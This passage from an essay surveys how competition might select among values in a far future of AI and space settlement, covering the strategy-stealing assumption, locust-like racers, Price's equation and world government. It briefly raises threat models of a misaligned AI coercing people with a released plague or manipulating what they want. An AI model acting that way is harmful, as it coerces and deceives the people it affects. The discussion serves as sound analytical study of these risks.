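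Copying is easier for a majority. If people prefer to work with others who share their values, a large group benefits more than a small one, and the small group cannot copy that advantage. Christiano thought the assumption was close enough to true to serve as a default, though not strictly true, and *The strategy-stealing assumption* lists eleven ways it could fail. He thought the most important was that people might be unable to build AIs that pursue human goals, in which case they could not use AI to copy what other AIs do.

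Another item on the list is that people care about things besides the distant future. If an AI with 1% of resources spends all of them on long-run influence and humans spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano called this a one-time advantage and suggested that a majority might recover the loss by taxing savers. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. If humans keep consuming a larger share of their resources than the AI does, the gap compounds, as it does between impatient and patient households.

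### Self-control, defence and aims that cannot wait

Hanson accepted much of Shulman's argument, including that a group with a large part of the frontier at the start could end up with a large part of the unburned resources. But the group would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use a site for its own ends only once that site had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. His answer depends on the probes copying their instructions accurately for billions of years.

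Postponing consumption also works only if settlers can hold what they have won. If attackers can easily take developed sites, the owners may have to put all their resources into weapons for as long as rivals exist. Shulman thought the huge distances between stars would protect settlers, though he accepted that the need for defence might disrupt very slow plans. For example, a civilisation might want to use its energy over trillions of years, because computers can do more with each unit of energy as the universe cools. If it could not defend its energy for that long, it could still use it quickly, but would get less computation from it. One commenter on a later debate put the chance that defenders have the advantage at roughly 80%, and so expected unrestrained competition with locusts to lose about 20% of the future's value.

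Some aims cannot wait. A plan whose benefits begin in ten billion years does nothing for someone who wants people alive today to have good lives. Preventing suffering caused by the expansion itself cannot wait either. One of Shulman's readers worried that the probes might be able to suffer, and would feel as if they were starving when they ran out of energy. Shulman thought this suffering would be small compared with what came later, since engines, fuel and shielding leave a probe little room for computing. The reader agreed that the probe would be on standby for most of the flight.

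People also have to survive the race if their AIs are to take instructions from them. An AI that wants only paperclips could threaten to release a plague that would hurt its rivals but not itself. It might also try to change what people want by talking to them. Christiano thought that people could protect themselves by going into cold storage or avoiding nearly all contact with others, but that many would be unwilling to do so.

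### Scruples, threats and recklessness

A group that refuses to lie, steal or kill cannot copy a strategy that requires these acts. Christiano thought such strong scruples would probably break the assumption, unless the majority could agree to suppress anyone who lacked them. The majority may be able to do this, and he noted that a large coalition can stop a minority instead of copying it.

Threats are harder to deal with. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% cannot match the threat, because they would lose far more by carrying it out.

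Wei Dai constructed a game to show that caution can be a disadvantage even if nobody carries out a threat. Two players, A and B, compete for a prize that only one can win, and either may end up destroying it. Both value their own victory at 3 and the prize's destruction at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's victory at 0.

A moves first. A can surrender, pass, or press a button that has a 60% chance of giving A the prize and otherwise destroys it. If A passes, B gets the same three choices. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

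If B gets a turn, B presses the button, because pressing is worth 60% of 3, or 1.8, and passing is worth only 1.5. A can work this out in advance. For A, passing is therefore worth 60% of 2, or 1.2, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. The prize survives without anyone risking it, but A, who cared more about avoiding destruction, gets none of it. If A had thought B's victory as bad as destruction, A would have pressed the button.

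In this game, the two players' payoffs don't add up to a fixed total, so Taylor's symmetry argument doesn't apply. A defender of the assumption replied that payoffs in the real contest nearly do add up to a fixed total for people who care mainly about long-run resources, provided they can build AIs that share their goals. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a technology that could destroy everything from anywhere. How much this game matters therefore depends on whether reckless groups will have that kind of technology.

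The writers who apply frontier selection to values expect reckless expanders to beat cautious ones, even without threats, if the two groups race separately. If the cautious ones join the reckless to restrain them, they slow the project down and gradually lose their places in it, except for those who do not push very hard for safety. A critic answered that this selection looks weak so far, because the people now competing to build very capable AI seem more power-hungry than average, but not drastically so. The reply was that the relevant race has not begun, since nobody has started to settle space yet.

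How much a civilisation loses by delaying launch to take precautions depends on how far away its rival starts. Each year of delay puts its probes about one light-year behind, however far they travel. If two civilisations are 1,000 light-years apart and one spends ten years on precautions, it still gets about 49.5% of the distant sites. If they are 10 light-years apart, the same delay loses it everything, because the other side's probes arrive just as it is ready to launch. If two factions start on the same planet and their probes travel at equal speed, the probes launched a year later arrive everywhere a year late.

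The cautious side can recover if it uses the delay to build faster probes. A probe that leaves a century late at 99.9% of light speed overtakes one at 99% after about 11,000 light-years.

### How much would racers burn?

Copying also fails if wasting resources is an advantage. In a 2025 talk on ways that good values could be at an inherent disadvantage, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of locusts that burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants to make paperclips would not do this, since it needs the galaxy for paperclips. Two groups that both want something left over can also agree to slow down and waste less, but locusts gain nothing from such a deal because they don't want anything left over.

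The size of the locusts' advantage depends on how much speed they can buy by burning more. The energy needed to bring a mass m to speed v, where c is the speed of light, is

$$E = mc^2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}} - 1\right)$$

This grows without limit as v approaches c. A probe also has to slow down when it arrives, and if it brakes with its own fuel, that fuel adds to the mass at launch. The table gives the energy in multiples of $mc^2$, the energy in the probe's own mass, and assumes a perfect braking engine that turns all its fuel into light.

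| Speed, as a share of light speed | Years behind light after a million light-years | Energy without braking fuel | Energy with braking fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 111,000 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| 99% | 10,100 | 6.1 | 86 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 21 | 960 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 70 | 9,900 |

Near the speed of light, each extra nine cuts the delay tenfold and, with braking fuel, costs about ten times as much energy.

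Participants in an online discussion that Wei Dai started disagreed about what this implies. Some argued that racers would have to burn almost all their resources, since whoever spends more energy arrives first. Others replied that a civilisation could send vast numbers of probes at nearly top speed using a tiny fraction of its resources, and that spending more energy would then gain it almost nothing.

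The numbers favour the second view, at least for speed alone. Launching a one-tonne probe at 99.99% of light speed, with fuel to brake, takes as much energy as the Sun gives off in about two thousandths of a second. If a racer instead spent a whole year of the Sun's output on that probe, it would reach a galaxy 10 billion light-years away within an hour of a light signal. However much more a rival burned, it could not gain more than that hour. (Real probes would do worse, because engines are imperfect and collisions with dust become more destructive at higher speeds.)

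Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimate that one solar system could supply enough energy and material to send a probe to every reachable galaxy. Their estimates of the launch time range from six hours to 11,000 years. If they are right, settlers do not need to use up one galaxy's resources to reach the next.

Another participant in the exchange once thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would waste most of a galaxy's resources, but after studying the question he lowered the probability to about 30%. He pointed out that Hanson's papers never estimate the fraction lost. A race across our galaxy at nearly light speed would take about 100,000 years, and a star like the Sun gives off only about a hundred-thousandth of its lifetime's light in that time. Racers could use all of that light and still leave nearly everything for later, unless they could consume stars faster.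 He also thought that settlers could reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, so frontier selection would have few generations in which to act.

Wei Dai suggested that small black holes might let settlers turn a star's mass into energy quickly. He also thought that racers might burn resources on more ships, including warships, even if extra speed was useless. To illustrate this, he imagined two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it spends. If player A spends $c_A$ and player B spends $c_B$, then A ends up with

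$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - c_A\right) + \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_B}$$

Each does best to use a quarter of a galaxy if the other does the same. Together they use up half of the first galaxy and still split the second evenly, which they could have done without using any of the first.

This result depends on how strongly spending affects who wins. If doubling one side's spending improved its odds by only 7%, each player would spend 2.5% of a galaxy.

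If a locust spends its entire half in the same game, the other player's best reply under Wei Dai's assumption is to spend about 21% of a galaxy, which wins 29% of the second galaxy. If doubling spending improves the odds by only 7%, the best reply is to spend about 2.4% of a galaxy, which wins 43% of the second.

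## What could slow or stop the selection?

If the players in Wei Dai's game could make enforceable promises to each other, neither would need to burn any of its galaxy. Such promises might slow competition. Selection on preferences could also slow or stop if any of the conditions it requires failed. Agents' preferences must differ, and the differences must last as resources grow and change hands. The differences must also affect how fast resources grow, and this effect must stay the same for long enough to matter.

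### Removing the conditions one at a time

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that connects most of these conditions. Write $\bar\rho$ for the average discount rate in an economy, weighted by wealth. In continuous time, a version of Price's equation is

$$\frac{d\bar\rho}{dt} = b\,\mathrm{Var}(\rho) + E\!\left[\frac{d\rho}{dt}\right]$$

Here Var(ρ) measures how much owners' discount rates differ, and b is the effect of a higher discount rate on the growth of wealth. The last term is the average change in owners' own discount rates, including changes when an heir takes over. With logarithmic utility, each extra percentage point in the discount rate slows growth by one percentage point, so b is −1. If households with a rate of 1% hold half of all wealth and households with a rate of 3% hold the other half, the average starts at 2% and at first falls by 0.01 percentage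 points a year.

If everyone has the same discount rate, Var(ρ) is zero and selection stops. Luck still moves wealth, but only between people with the same preference. If heirs are no more patient than anyone else, the last term raises the average discount rate again, which is why patient owners held only 19% of wealth in the model with a new heir every 30 years.

A law can stop selection for patience. If everyone had to spend exactly 3% of their wealth a year, patient owners would gain nothing from their patience. But when everyone saves the same fraction and the economy is risky, attitudes to risk help decide who survives, so the same law could start selection on those attitudes.

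Changes in what competition rewards can also keep selection from getting far. If one type grows a percentage point a year faster than its rival, it goes from 1% of all resources to 99% in about 920 years. If instead a new technology arrives every 50 years and gives that advantage to one of the two types at random, the ratio between them typically takes about 17,000 years to move that far. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, suggests that such rapid change explains why so many disadvantageous practices survive today. His example is countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer.

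This slows selection only while technology keeps changing. Assadi adds that if there is a limit to how much wealth people can get from fixed resources, population growth might eventually push incomes back to subsistence. People would then have little to spare for anything that did not help them compete.

### Futures that nobody chooses

Assadi, who wrote the paper at the Center for the Governance of AI, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Under this definition, such a future could be good or bad. The definition excludes compromises that the main powers would have accepted at the start, and competition set up on purpose, such as elections.

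Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from an acre than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. He thinks most people would have rejected the change if anyone could have asked them.

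Competition can produce such a future by changing what people want, or by holding everyone to a set of practices because anyone who dropped them would fall behind. Changes in what people want are harder to undo, because even if competition stopped after a thousand years and the survivors could then choose freely, it would already have altered their preferences.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined an extreme case in which minds run on computers and can copy and modify themselves. Much of what people value, such as humour, art, play and love, may have spread because it helped our ancestors attract mates and allies. If computer minds could demonstrate their abilities with less effort, for example by letting others inspect them directly, those that still spent time on these pursuits would fall behind those that only worked. Minds might also replace parts of themselves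 with more efficient standard modules until nobody was conscious, though the economy could keep growing and producing complex technology.

Bostrom suggested that consciousness and play might be handicaps in such an economy, but nobody knows whether they would be. He gave a firmer argument that only coordination across the whole civilisation could be a remedy under these conditions, because a country that banned the most ruthless kinds of mind would lose ground to countries that allowed them. The coordination would have to change what competition rewards. Suppose the wealth of minds that enjoy themselves grows by 4.5% a year and the wealth of minds that only work grows by 5%. A yearly tax of 0.5% on the second group's wealth would keep each group's share roughly constant. But the longer the first group waits, the less power it has to impose the tax.

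### A government for the whole world

A world government could impose such a tax, or ban practices that nobody wants but that help their users compete. Assadi thinks a world government is one of three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future, along with strong agreements between separate powers and a strong advantage for defenders.

One reason to expect a world government is that the largest units of organisation have kept growing, from single cells to animals and from hunting bands to empires. Countries might also hand over power voluntarily. For instance, they have adopted similar rules on human cloning, though no authority compelled them to. A new ideology could unite them too. Assadi points out that someone in the year 600 who wondered whether one state would ever rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought only of the Persian and Byzantine empires and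 missed the rise of Islam.

Conquest is another route. According to Assadi, the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. The 95% figure looks too high, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to 76%. That would still be a huge advantage.

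No state has ever ruled the whole world. Several countries might accelerate at about the same time, and nuclear weapons let poor states hold out against rich ones. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence. Scholars also disagree about whether a world state would be stable (*World Government*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). Stability matters because even a government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time that Earth can support life.

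### Agreements between rivals

People can sometimes restrain competition without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing by dividing their waters into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved to the next one each day. The fishers enforced the system themselves. Countries have also agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

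Agreements about power are harder to keep. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some land. They could split the land 60/40 and avoid the war, but the first country might use its new strength to demand the rest. Assadi discusses several ways to make promises more binding. Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty. Rivals might also jointly build machines that enforce their agreements automatically.

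The same technology can help cheats. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write inspection software that looked honest but let a country pass off fake warheads as real ones, and so claim to have dismantled more than it had. The winning program accepted objects that contained very little nuclear material. Some writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this would be easy if those AIs resemble today's machine-learning systems, whose code may be about as opaque to them as our brains are to us.

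Agreement would also be easier if people wanted similar things or had less to fight about. Assadi considers whether moral views will converge as people learn more. He also considers the argument that rich people should accept more bargains if utility is logarithmic or levels off even faster, because they have much to lose from a conflict and little to gain. He notes that this depends on people staying as easily satisfied as they are now. The survival index is a reason to doubt that they will, because in the standard model a growing economy favours a low γ. Until an agreement is in place, competition therefore removes influence from the people who would find it easiest to agree.

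### When defence is easy

If attackers can't take what others hold, a group can ignore its competitors. For thousands of years farmers could not reach the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, and the hunter-gatherers there kept their way of life without an agreement or a government. Distance might also protect settlers in space. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies too far apart to affect one another.

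Defence lets a group keep the resources it holds, but its share of the total still shrinks if other groups expand faster. A group that wants as many happy lives as possible would therefore have to race for resources first and turn to its own aims later, like Shulman's Eudaimonians.

Assadi sees two obstacles to defence: future weapons may favour attackers, and people may be unwilling to give up consumption now for benefits in the distant future. Even so, defence is an exception to Bostrom's claim that only large-scale coordination could stop the selection. His claim holds where rivals can take or buy whatever a slower group owns.

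Assadi combines his conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

$$P(\text{evolutionary}) \;\ge\; P(\text{no world government}) \times P(\text{no strong agreements}) \times P(\text{no strong defence})$$

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. Someone who puts each at 50% gets a bound of 12.5%. To get below 1%, they would have to be about 80% sure that each condition holds, even if the earlier ones failed. Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility, not to recommend particular numbers.

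The bound applies only if humanity survives, and only if competition is certain to determine the future when all three conditions fail. If technology never stops changing, the second assumption may be wrong. On the other hand, a world government would only make it *possible* to choose the future, so the true probability could be well above the bound.

### Exact copying

Digital agents might be able to keep their preferences fixed far more reliably than families or firms can. Assadi notes that software need not age or die and can correct errors when it copies itself, and that its owners might undo any drift in its preferences by restoring an earlier version.

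An agent can protect its goals from copying errors by keeping three copies and going by the majority. Suppose each copying has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting a goal. After 10 million generations, a lineage that keeps a single copy has almost certainly changed. If it keeps three and compares them every generation, the goal changes only if two copies fail together. That happens about three times in a trillion, so the chance of any change over 10 million generations is about 0.003%. This assumes that the copies fail independently. The method also protects only the goal as written, and an agent that learns more about the world may come to interpret the same words differently.

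Exact copying limits selection to the preferences that exist at the start. Suppose a population starts with types that grow by between 1% and 2% a year. If they copy themselves exactly and their circumstances don't change, the population's growth rate can approach 2% but never exceed it. If copies sometimes differ from the original, a type that grows by 2.1% may appear, then one that grows by 2.2%, and so on up to some physical limit, and the winners might have preferences that nobody had at the start.

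But exact copying does not stop competition among the types that already exist. In fact, it makes the result more extreme. Take two types, one of which grows g faster than the other, and suppose copying errors turn a fraction u of the faster type's holdings into the slower type each year. If s is the slower type's share,

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -g\,s(1-s) + u(1-s)$$

Suppose the faster-growing type's growth advantage is g, and copying mistakes turn it into the slower type at rate u. In the long run the slower type keeps a share of u/g. If g is one percentage point and u is 0.1%, that share is 10%. If error correction makes mistakes a thousand times rarer, the share falls to 0.01%.

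People who want to preserve today's mix of values would need to copy those values exactly and keep each one's share steady, for example through a treaty or secure borders. A treaty without exact copying is not enough, because the signatories' successors may no longer want what it protects. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that an institution run by advanced AI could combine the two and pursue the same aims for millions of years. Most of the world's economic and military powers would have to set it up and give it the means to defend itself.

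### What it costs to stop

Hanson thinks it would be hard to stop selection and unwise to try. In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post on Overcoming Bias, he predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants will know that they simply want more descendants. He reasons that today's mix of urges works in familiar surroundings, but an explicit goal would guide them better in new ones. A world government would not necessarily prevent this, because if it decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those best at winning its approval. The only alternative Hanson sees is to slow all such change almost to a stop, which would require a strong government over the whole civilisation and would work only until that civilisation met expanding aliens.

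Hanson also expects a world government to decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he points to the nuclear industry, where strong regulation has greatly raised costs, and to the many empires that have risen and fallen. The empires are weaker evidence than the industry, because most of them had outside enemies and a world government would have none. But without rivals, a bad government could last longer. Bryan Caplan has warned that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its subjects would have no better place to compare it with. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson adds the danger of a government that pursues bad goals competently.

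In a later post, *the past and future of good and evil*, Hanson questions whether weak competition preserves values. He argues that where selection is weak, culture drifts, often towards habits that harm the groups that adopt them. If so, suppressing competition to protect today's values would protect something that is already changing fast. He would prefer to combine what we cherish with institutions that compete well. For example, he suggests that foundations reinvest all their returns until interest rates fall to the rate of economic growth, so that patient owners would take over much as they do in Ramsey's model. Exact copying might answer his worry about drift, since it could keep values fixed without competition.

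Hanson's warning about patience is harder to answer. In an Overcoming Bias post about long views, he fears that the distant future will always be neglected if ordinary people discount the future and always stay in charge. A government that faithfully served people who discount the future at 2% a year would refuse to give up one unit of satisfaction now for 10,000 units in 500 years.

Hanson calls a future ruled by patient units a "wonderfully good outcome", though he accepts that they might fight over its direction. His other post makes this less reassuring, because the units that competition makes patient would, by his own argument, care mainly about their own descendants. They would plan for the distant future, but perhaps not for anything people today would value. People who want both long-term planning and a future they value could stop the competition and set aside some resources for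 agents built to be patient on behalf of others. They would have to decide whether to make that sacrifice using their current discount rates.
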